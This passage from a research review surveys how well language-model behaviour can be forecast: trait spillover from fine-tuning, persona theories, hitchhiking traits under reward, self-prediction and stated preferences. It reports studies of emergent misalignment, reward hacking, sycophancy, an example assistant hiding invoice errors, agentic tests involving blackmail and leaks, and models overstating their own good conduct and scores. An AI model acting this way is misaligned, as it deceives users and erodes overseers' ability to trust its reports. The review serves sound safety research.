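To make a forecast, the researchers represented each value as a vector and assumed that training on one value would strengthen others with similar vectors. Vectors from the model's activations reached a correlation of 0.45, while vectors from written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. Two values with similar descriptions can lead a model to act quite differently, and the same text-comparison program did considerably better when it compared examples of the behaviour instead.

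A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture one-way effects. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any such method to a correlation of about 0.89, which is the correlation between the measured effects and the same effects averaged over both directions. This limit is generous, since even effects with no symmetry would score about 0.71. Still, 0.45 is far below 0.89.

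The researchers also trained a separate copy of one model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then placed a reply that violated those values in the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its training. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar activation vectors held to their values more firmly (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this.

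The measured effects agreed closely between models trained with the same method. The correlation between any two such models was between 0.87 and 0.94, even across families and sizes. Between different methods, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, even when both were used on the same model. Preference training on an Olmo model is therefore a better guide to the effects of preference training on a Qwen model than supervised fine-tuning on that Qwen model is. The two methods also used different data, which may account for part of the gap.

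### Why some forecasts do so much better

Generalisation seems almost lawful in Mukherjee and colleagues' plots, while Hunter and colleagues conclude that it "remains hard to predict". The forecasts behind these results differ mainly in what the forecaster has already measured. Correlations reach 0.7 to 0.9 when the forecaster has results from the same training on other models. They are around 0.45 to 0.6 with measurements of the untrained target model, such as its activations or its response to a system prompt, and between 0.05 and 0.35 with only a theory or a description. The studies cover different traits and score them differently, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the order is the same within each study that allows the comparison.

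Chen and colleagues also found with their datasets that forecasts improved more from seeing how a weaker model had changed than from reading additional training examples. A developer who plans to make a large assistant more cooperative would learn more by first training a small model with the same data and method than by asking a frontier model for a forecast. None of these studies shows how well results from models with 4 to 120 billion weights carry over to the largest ones. Training a small model first also can't reveal a side effect that nobody has thought to measure in it.

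### Does training select a character?

A good theory could make forecasts possible where no related results exist. The leading candidate develops the idea that Evans offered for emergent misalignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To forecast the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character. In the notation of probability,

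P(character | training data) ∝ P(training data | character) · P(character).

Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes it more likely to be malicious in general. Writing insecure code is not evidence of malice if the user asked for it, which fits what Betley and Evans's team found. The theory also covers stranger cases, such as a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

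There is good evidence that models represent something like characters and that these representations affect behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Artificially strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

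Traits also change in groups, as one would expect if training changed a whole character. In Hunter and colleagues' data, three clusters of traits account for about half of the variation and appear in all three models. For example, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and a liking for risk rise and fall together.

A version of the theory has produced a useful forecast. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every system prompt, and local characters that particular prompts bring out. A habit trained under a prompt that brings out something close to the default should spread to other prompts, while one trained under a prompt that brings out a very different character should stay confined to that prompt. They trained 120 versions of two models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning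 goblins or exploiting flaws in coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. Before each run, they measured how far the activations under that prompt were from the default. The greater this distance, the more the behaviour tended to stay within its prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

They also tested the idea by intervention. Sycophancy was 26 percentage points more common under a "playful" prompt than under other prompts. The gap shrank to 5.6 points when they first trained the model to respond under the playful prompt as it did by default, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The theory can therefore help forecast how far a habit will spread across prompts. It doesn't specify which other traits will change, and it has been less useful for predicting that. One of the theories Hunter and colleagues gave Claude was a version of persona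 selection, and it did not clearly improve the forecasts.

The formula above also includes the training data but not the training method, so the same data should select the same character however the developer trains. In Hunter and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced quite different spillover, which they think persona selection doesn't explain. A defender of persona selection could answer that the training data differed too, because fine-tuning used responses written by other models, while reinforcement learning rewarded the target model's own responses.

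That answer doesn't hold for the experiment in Drake and Eberstadt (2026), *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning, a cheaper and widely used method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Low-rank training produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. It also moved the activations towards the misaligned character, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

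Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with few adjustable weights fits the insecure code most easily by learning a generally bad character, whereas a model that can change all its weights can learn only the narrow habit. However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice caused broad misalignment in more than 20% of answers. This may be why Mukherjee and colleagues, who compared low-rank and full fine-tuning on medical advice, saw little difference between them. Drake and Eberstadt studied one family of models and trained some of them only once, so their account of when each outcome occurs is tentative.

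In a further experiment, they pushed the activations away from the misaligned character while training on the bad medical advice. If the character caused the spread, as the simple persona theory holds, this should have reduced it. Instead, the rate of misaligned answers rose in all three repetitions, from about 24% to about 50%. A developer who relied on the theory would have made the model worse.

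The persona explanation therefore seems to describe one way a trait can spread, but it doesn't let a forecaster predict whether the trait will spread that way in a given training run. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for abandoning such descriptions of models as people and instead explaining the spread by how similar the training data are to what the base model already represents.

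### Spread without a character

For reinforcement learning, a trait can also spread simply because it tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait through a population under natural selection. If *s* measures how strongly a response shows a trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that response, then the average level of the trait changes by

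Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

A second term is needed only if the score of a given response can change, as it might when *s* depends on the model's activations. Suppose half of the office assistant's reports hide an error. A training step makes these reports 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely, perhaps because users rate smooth reports more highly. The covariance is 0.05, so the rate of concealment rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward did not measure whether reports hid errors.

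The researchers tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, while following these hints is right at least 50% of the time, so agreement with the user rose along with the reward. The Price equation closely tracked this growth in sycophancy.

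That accuracy is less impressive as a forecast than it looks. The equation is an identity, and the researchers could compute *ω* only after each step, because it compares the probabilities before and after. Before training, however, a developer could sample the model's responses, score them for both the reward and the unwanted trait, and check whether the two are correlated. In the arithmetic test, this check would have shown that agreeing with the user was correlated with higher reward.

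## Can behaviour be predicted from a description of the scenario?

A company that buys an office assistant usually knows little about how the developer trained it, but knows what work the assistant will do. The company can therefore describe a scenario in which a manager asks for a report whose figures should not change and the assistant finds an invoice entered twice. It could then ask the assistant itself, or another forecaster, how often the report will leave out the error. Blandfort and Pawar ran a broad test of such forecasts and compared them with forecasts that draw on more information.

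### Nine tests of behaviour

They used nine behavioural evaluations. The last two columns show how well two kinds of forecast correlated with the measured rates.

| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Model predicts itself from the exact test items | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer because it carries more points | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Exam accuracy | Answering correctly | 0.43 | 0.83 |
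| MASK | Asserting, under pressure, something the model does not believe | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| PropensityBench | Using a harmful tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Airline hand-offs | Passing a customer to a human colleague | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | 0.26 | 0.31 |
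| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Airline rules | Breaking company policy for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 |

In the two airline tests, the model works as a booking agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and can make changes to a simulated database. A customer, played by another model, keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software doesn't block forbidden changes, so whether one happens depends on the agent.

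The twelve model entries are six small or mid-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that are each entered twice, with and without extended reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen forecasting methods. They chose each method's settings using one part of the data, then froze the settings and scored the methods once on the rest. Of 13 results they had specified in writing before this final test, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

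### One model and 23 exam subjects

The sycophancy test uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 23 of which were in the final test. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, answers 20 questions in each subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The behaviour rate for a subject is the share of Llama's initially correct answers that it then abandons.

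For the simplest forecast, the researchers describe this situation to Llama, name the subject and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama's estimate is zero for every subject, which is too low. Because the estimate is constant, it counts as a correlation of zero.

They then show Llama the actual questions, with the user's objections, and ask for a prediction on each one. Averaged by subject, these predictions correlate with the measured rates at 0.20. The cross-model mean, here the average rate at which other models gave up correct answers in each subject, correlates at 0.37 and requires no queries to Llama.

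### Is the forecast about this model?

The results for all models and evaluations follow the same pattern.

| Information | Forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario description | Target model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Scenario description | Target model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Two descriptions | Target model picks where it is likelier to act | 0.22 |
| Target's measured rates in other conditions | Target model, about itself | 0.19 |
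| Target's measured rates in other conditions | Outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Target model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | Target model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Cross-model mean | 0.53 |

The rise from 0.04 to 0.24 is unlikely to mean that models know their own tendencies and need only the details of a situation to apply that knowledge. A model predicts its own rates about as well when asked about AI agents in general (0.28) as when asked about itself (0.24), and the difference could easily be chance. The average of what other models predict for themselves is a better guide to the target model than the target's own prediction. Each model's predictions also correlated almost as well with the other models' behaviour (0.25)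 as with its own (0.27).

The analyst's lead over the target models, 0.28 to 0.19, is larger than chance would explain, but Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster than some of the models it was compared with. One test separated forecasting skill from self-knowledge by having each of the six smaller models read its own record and the records of the other five. The models did no better with their own record (0.24) than with another model's (0.25). A company that has logs of the assistant's past reports could therefore give them to any capable model instead of asking the assistant itself.

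Forecasts from a bare description depended considerably on wording. In a follow-up on the smaller models, changing only the final question, so that it asked about AI agents in general instead of "you", raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19. When the researchers also rewrote the description without the word "you", the two versions of the question scored 0.07 and 0.06. The generic question's advantage therefore depended on how the description was worded, but no version showed any sign of self-knowledge. With the exact test items, every version scored between 0.32 and 0.38.

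Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models given a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a rate 7 points higher. They underestimated their own rates most on PropensityBench, by 42 points on average. Explaining exactly how a test worked lowered some models' predictions of their own bad behaviour. One Gemini model first predicted that it would choose the over-valued wrong answers 75% of the time, but predicted 0% once the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

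Asking models the generic question, about agents in general, removes most of this understatement but doesn't give more accurate rates. The mean absolute error was 27 percentage points for the generic question, 25 for self-report and 18 for the cross-model mean. On reward hacking, models' answers to the generic question were 31 points too high. If the office assistant says it would never hide an error, the company learns very little, and asking about assistants in general still wouldn't give it a usable rate.

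### How much there is to know about one model

A forecast can be specific to one model only if that model differs from the rest. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the behaviour as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the target model's rates and the cross-model mean, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, other models' behaviour explains 44% of the variation that a perfect forecaster could predict, and the remaining 56% is specific to the target.

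This share was about 4% for exam accuracy, 10% for reward hacking, 62% for PropensityBench, 69% for the airline hand-offs, 76% for DiscrimEval and about 97% for breaking airline rules. Models score poorly on the same exam subjects, but they differ in which customers' demands they give in to. The failure of self-prediction therefore tells us little on exam accuracy, where almost none of the behaviour is specific to the model. It tells us more on DiscrimEval, where much of the behaviour is specific to the model and the model is given everything that defines the case.

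The estimates depend on which other models are in the pool, and models may be unable to report some of the model-specific variation. The airline results also use only seven conditions per model. Still, no method came close to the ceiling on airline rules, where the best correlation was 0.24.

Long tasks are also harder to forecast, because even the exact test items show only how the tasks begin. The researchers therefore had another model turn each description into short scenarios. They ran the target model on these and used its behaviour as the forecast. The average correlation was only 0.14, but on agentic misalignment it reached 0.56, the best result of any method. That fell to 0.27 when the scenario-writing model was shown the real test prompts. It copied their format, an inbox full of e-mails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. The scenarios it wrote from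 the description alone had gone straight to the decision. A company that wants to rehearse the invoice case should probably focus more on making the manager's wishes clear than on copying its ledger exactly.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the frontier models' predictions from the exact items correlated with their behaviour at 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the smaller models. Some frontier models never misbehaved in the agent tests, either because they were well behaved or because they recognised a test.

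Fine-tuning improved models' predictions of their own behaviour only for the kinds of prediction they were trained on. Training a model on its own measured rates of behaviour helped it forecast rates of that kind, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before training. In another experiment, training Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next answer, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on new prompts from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

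### Predicting a score before the test exists

Forecasts from descriptions have done better at predicting how many answers a model will get right. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) introduced Precog, a collection of 2,290 entries drawn from 1,519 papers. Each entry pairs a description of a benchmark and its set-up with the score a model achieved. The description includes details such as the task, the source of the data, the number of answer options and the prompting method, but omits the benchmark's name and all results. A forecaster must predict the score, from 0 to 100, without seeing any test questions.

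On 1,523 results published in 2025, after the forecasters' training data ended, GPT-5 predicted scores with a mean absolute error of 14.6 points. That is a little over a third lower than the error from always guessing the average score, which was 23.0. An open model, Qwen3-32B, had an error of 19.6. Programs that looked for similar descriptions and predicted similar scores had errors above 21, only slightly better than guessing the average.

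People also found the task hard. Six graduate students and a professor, all working on language processing and machine learning, each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for guessing the average. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' study, in which specialists did poorly at picking between research ideas.

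GPT-5's more confident forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Its error on accuracy scores fell to as little as 9.9 points when Park and colleagues kept only its most confident forecasts. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which planned benchmarks would be too easy, and run a small pilot of the benchmarks where the model is less confident.

Papers often repeat one another's results, so some answers could have leaked. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's own web search, an audit found that about 70% of the papers containing the answers could be identified. They replaced it with a restricted search that excluded those papers. They also ran a live test in September 2025, forecasting 79 results from 52 new papers before search engines had indexed them. The error was 15.0 points without search and 14.0 with it, while guessing the average gave 25.5. GPT-5's accuracy therefore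 did not depend on having seen the answers. In a final test on their own paper, GPT-5 predicted a mean error of 16.0 for itself, and the actual figure was 14.7.

### Why scores are easier than conduct

A capability test has right answers, and a model normally answers as well as it can, so its score depends largely on the task. For example, guessing scores about 25% on a four-option quiz, and long documents make questions harder. Forecasters can also compare the task with thousands of published results. The Precog results for 2025 come almost entirely from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the forecaster mostly had to judge how hard each task was for a familiar kind of model.

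An assistant's behaviour depends on more than the difficulty of the task. Two assistants equally able to spot a duplicate invoice may differ in whether they mention it, depending on how each weighs honesty against a manager's wishes. A description of the scenario doesn't include how an assistant weighs them. A model asked about this may also give the answer that seems proper, whether or not it is accurate, as the denials on PropensityBench suggest.

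The division isn't absolute. Reward hacking is a matter of conduct, yet the cross-model mean predicted it better than any other behaviour. And models given only a description of an exam subject predicted their own accuracy with a correlation of just 0.06. This may be so much worse than GPT-5's performance on Precog partly because Precog mixes easy and very hard benchmarks of many kinds, while the exam subjects all come from one multiple-choice test. Predicting that a model will score higher on a simple quiz than on competition mathematics is easier than ranking 23 subjects whose scores may be close together.

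The accuracy required also differs. A forecast that is off by 15 points can still help someone plan a benchmark. For the office assistant, a forecast of 17% that could be off by that much would be consistent with hiding anywhere from 2% to 32% of errors.

### One belief behind many answers

Models can still be highly predictable once a forecaster has seen their answers to related questions about the same case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely the event was and 13 about a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

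They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = *σ*(*α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]),

where *σ* is the logistic function. The constants *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ belong to the question and stay the same for every case, and *β*ⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. When the model states a probability outright, the formula assumes that its answers scatter around *z*.

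Suppose the office assistant must decide whether to hold payment on the second invoice, and the fitted constants are *α* = 2.77 and *β* = 2. If it believes there is a 50% chance that the invoice is a duplicate, it will hold the payment 94% of the time. At 20%, it is equally likely to hold the payment or make it. At 10%, it will hold the payment about 16% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, *R*² was between 60% and 90%, so this single number accounted for most of the variation in the unseen answers. Weaker models were much less consistent. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions.

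The consistency held when the form of the question changed. A model might be told that it should act if the probability is above 20%, that missing a true case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it can make a bet that wins four points or loses one. All three instructions imply the same threshold. The researchers fitted the formula on two of these forms in two domains and used it to predict answers to the third form in the third domain. *R*² remained roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the best models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to make an equivalent decision.

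A forecaster may not need many answers. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined.

These results and the correlation of 0.04 for self-reports come from forecasters with very different evidence, so they may not conflict. Smolin and Wilder's forecaster has already seen the model's answers about the same patient or player. Someone with only a description of the scenario has no such answers and would first have to guess what the model will believe about the case. The consistency also doesn't show that the belief is peculiar to one model, because other models might reach much the same belief from the same medical record.

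The questions also differ. A model's statement that a patient probably has kidney disease is a judgement about the world, and the instructions then specify how to act on it, whereas its statement that it would never deceive its manager is a forecast of its own conduct when honesty and obedience conflict. Knowing that the assistant is 95% sure the invoice is a duplicate would help the company predict how it would bet on that, but not whether it would report the duplicate to a manager who had made clear that the figures should stay as they were.

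A model's belief about the same case can also differ between runs. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about one case, then sampled several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. An answer generally predicted the model's other answers better when both came from the same line of reasoning.

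### Do explanations help the forecaster?

If one answer helps to predict another, an explanation of that answer might help more. An early test of this idea, *ALMANACS* (2023), gave discouraging results. Mills, Su and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including hiring, power-seeking and sycophancy. Each question came from a template with five gaps, such as a person's role or motive, and each gap could be filled in 15 ways. The test questions included new fillings, so the forecaster could not just look up a similar case.

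GPT-4 acted as the forecaster for two small models with about 3 and 7 billion weights. It saw ten earlier questions with the target model's probability of answering "yes", and in some conditions an explanation of each answer. Some of these explanations were the target model's own reasons. Others gave a similar question with a different answer, or listed the words that had most influenced the model according to its internal computations. Mills and colleagues measured the error as

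*y* ln(*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) ln[(1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*)],

where *y* is the target model's true probability of "yes" and *ŷ* is the forecast. This is the expected log score minus the part caused by the model's own randomness, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

Always predicting the average gave errors of 0.15 and 0.17 for the two models. With ten examples of behaviour and no explanations, GPT-4 reduced these to 0.10 and 0.08. Adding explanations did not reliably reduce the errors further, and they stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 for every kind of explanation tested.

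GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. In a test where a simple formula replaced the target model, telling GPT-4 roughly how each gap affected the answer cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and revealing the formula's actual weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people who forecast part of the test also did no better overall with explanations, and they were usually less accurate than GPT-4.

More recent models explain themselves more usefully, at least for cases that are very similar. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the judgement on a second case that usually differed in only one or two details. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

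gain = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without),

where *A* is the forecasters' accuracy with or without the explanation. An improvement from 80% to 85% would be a gain of 25%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the forecasters' mistakes.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, though a forecaster who trusted its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

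Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether explanations of a model's activations help predict behaviour found in ordinary use. A forecaster read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit to the prompt would greatly change how often a certain behaviour occurred. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that translate the target model's activations into words or recognisable concepts. None of the tools improved the forecasts, although all three had helped researchers find habits that others had deliberately trained into models. The tools' output often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other.

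Some of the edits were tiny. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. A scenario description that said only that a user wanted a program explained would fit both versions.

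## Does the model itself hold information that improves the forecast?

A model reads every word of its prompt, including details that a scenario description leaves out, so it may hold information that would improve a forecast. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than when asked about AI agents in general. That result concerns what models write when asked, but a forecaster can also record the target model's activations while it reads the prompt, or train a copy of the model to make forecasts. In the office assistant example, the company could ask the assistant whether it would mention the duplicate invoice, measure its activations just before it starts the report, or train a copy of it on thousands of past reports.

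### Asking a model about itself

The claim that a model can predict its own behavior better than other models can comes largely from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They wanted to know whether models can introspect, which they define as having knowledge about themselves that comes from their internal states and not from their training data.

The researchers first recorded how a model responded to many short prompts. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about its responses without writing out the responses. The questions asked for details such as the third letter of its reply, or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned a second model on the same questions, using the first model's behaviour as the right answers. Both models had then seen the same evidence about the first, so a more capable second model should have predicted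 the first at least as well as the first predicted itself.

Llama-3-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In another comparison, self-predictions were correct 49.4% of the time and a different model's predictions 36.6% of the time. The self-predicting models were also better calibrated. When Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model again to change its behaviour, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

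The advantage held only for simple tasks. It disappeared when responses were long, and the training did not help models predict their own sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar later ran into the same limit when they trained Llama-3.3-70B.

One of the two main objections to calling this introspection comes from Song and colleagues, whose argument is summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, and they found that it predicts itself no better than this similarity explains. For a forecaster, this would mean that a closely related model might predict the target almost as well as the target itself.

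The other objection appears in the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A sceptic suggests that the fine-tuned model merely rephrases the question. When asked for the third letter of the reply it would give to a prompt, it would work out the reply and read off the letter. One of the researchers answers that doing this correctly is still a minimal kind of introspection when different models would reply differently. This method would work only for replies short enough for the model to compute internally in one go, which would explain the failure on long outputs. It would also be of little use to the company, which could just as easily run the assistant on a short prompt. The company most needs a forecast for long tasks that are expensive or risky to run.

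### Do stated preferences predict conduct?

A developer could also ask a model what it prefers and try to infer how it will act. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study that used 72 entities a user might donate to. They asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of entities, then ranked the entities from those choices using the Elo system used in chess. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

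The researchers then compared the preferences with behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two entities for a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a $100,000 donation among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a donation | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when this earns the entity money | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, about −0.24 in one, none in two |
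| Success on longer agent tasks | No effect found |

The first two results are less impressive as forecasts than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The instructions for the paired choices also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The correlations also don't show that the preferences are specific to each model, because if most models prefer the same charities, one model's ranking would predict another's advice too.

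The refusals are more informative, since nobody had asked the models to refuse selectively. The researchers repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. In three of the models, the reasons given for refusing changed along with the refusal rate. When these models refused to advise on the entities they liked most, they said the choice was a personal one for the user 96–99% of the time. For the entities they liked least, they gave that reason only 51–61% of the time and more often said they had to stay neutral.

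For task performance, the correlation is high but the effect is tiny. In a later version of their study, Slama and colleagues report that the two models that answered more accurately for preferred entities did so by less than one percentage point. They could detect this difference only because each model answered thousands of questions. Knowing these models' preferences would let someone predict the order of their scores fairly well but would barely improve predictions of the scores themselves. The researchers also kept the models' written reasoning to a minimum, so the results describe quick answers better than considered ones.

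*Value Leakage* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the finding that preferences have no effect on longer tasks. It found that when an agent task earned a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. Both results could be right, because a model may give up sooner on some tasks and still succeed about as often overall.

Stated preferences can also make a model look better than it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models standard one-off choices that economists and psychologists use to measure people's concern for others, and also inferred the models' preferences from their moves in strategic games. Every model gave great weight to the environment in the one-off choices but much less in the games. The models also appeared to care less about a partner's payoff in the games. An assistant that ranks candour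 highly in a questionnaire might give it less weight when a manager is pressing for a report.

### Agents that forecast their own scores

If introspection fails because a long task is too much to work out in advance, asking the agent after it has done the work might help. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), 14 recent models each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could test their work on the examples provided, but the final score came from hidden cases. A score of 0% means the result was no better than the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best achievable. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 54.6%.

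For each attempt, the researchers gave the same model the task instructions and a log of its actions, and asked it to forecast its score on the hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 and 40 points, with a mean of 21. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time. In 44% of attempts, the true score was below the range.

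Most of the error came from overestimating how well the work would generalise to new cases. Scores on the provided examples were about 18 points higher than on the hidden cases, but the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. Even on 14 tasks where they predicted their scores on the provided examples closely, they predicted a gap of 7 points when the actual gap was 20. In about half of the attempts, the agent had written that its work might not generalise, yet its forecasts for those attempts were just as inflated as the others.

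The forecasts still helped to rank attempts. A user who submitted whichever of eight attempts had the highest forecast would get 41% of the improvement available from choosing with hindsight. Choosing by the score on the provided examples would do slightly better, at 50%. Subtracting 21 points from every forecast wouldn't correct them, because the error varies too much. Scores on the provided examples nearly matched the hidden scores when the task was to train a model to solve chess puzzles, but were 70 points higher when it was to fill cloud gaps in satellite images.

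These forecasts are about the quality of finished work, which depends on the hidden cases as well as on the model, so they test self-knowledge less directly than Binder and colleagues' questions do. The company still faces a similar practical problem, because an assistant that has checked its report only against the ledger entries it happened to look at will probably be too confident that the report is right.

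### Predicting the effects of one's own training

A model might also be asked to predict how further training would change it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark showed that models do this badly without practice, and one team has tried to teach them the skill.

The researchers used 100 topics on which people seek advice, such as careers and finance. For each pair of topics, they fine-tuned a copy of a model on bad advice about the first and recorded how it then answered questions about the second. They then trained the original model to give the same answers when its prompt contained examples of that bad advice. The model thus learned to respond as if it had been fine-tuned on the examples in its prompt, which models do not reliably do without this training. The researchers trained it on 2,500 pairs and tested it on topics left out of the training.

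The method worked with a model of 4 billion weights. The model's answers were closer to the fine-tuned copies' level of misalignment than either the answers of an untrained model that saw the same examples or forecasts based on average results for the subject. With half a billion weights, the method did no better than the averages. The method also had some success in predicting how training on one everyday preference would affect others, for instance how training a model to want to be an artist would affect its preference for handling stress through creative activities.

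However, a person could probably guess most of these effects. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model to answer questions about places with the old German names of cities now in Poland, such as Danzig. When asked afterwards which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, it named Poland and Germany. A model given the same examples in its prompt, without the fine-tuning, answered Ukraine and Russia, and the model trained to predict generalisation answered Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers also wanted to test the method on more surprising cases, such as the model that adopted Hitler's persona after training on harmless facts, but they could not reproduce those effects in models of up to 14 billion weights. It is unknown whether a model can learn to predict the kind of result that surprised researchers in 2025.

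### Reading activations before the first word

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and the resulting activations may indicate what it will do. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict an outcome directly from these activations, without anyone having to interpret them. It is simpler than the translation tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusing a request, a linear probe has the form

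*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *c*),

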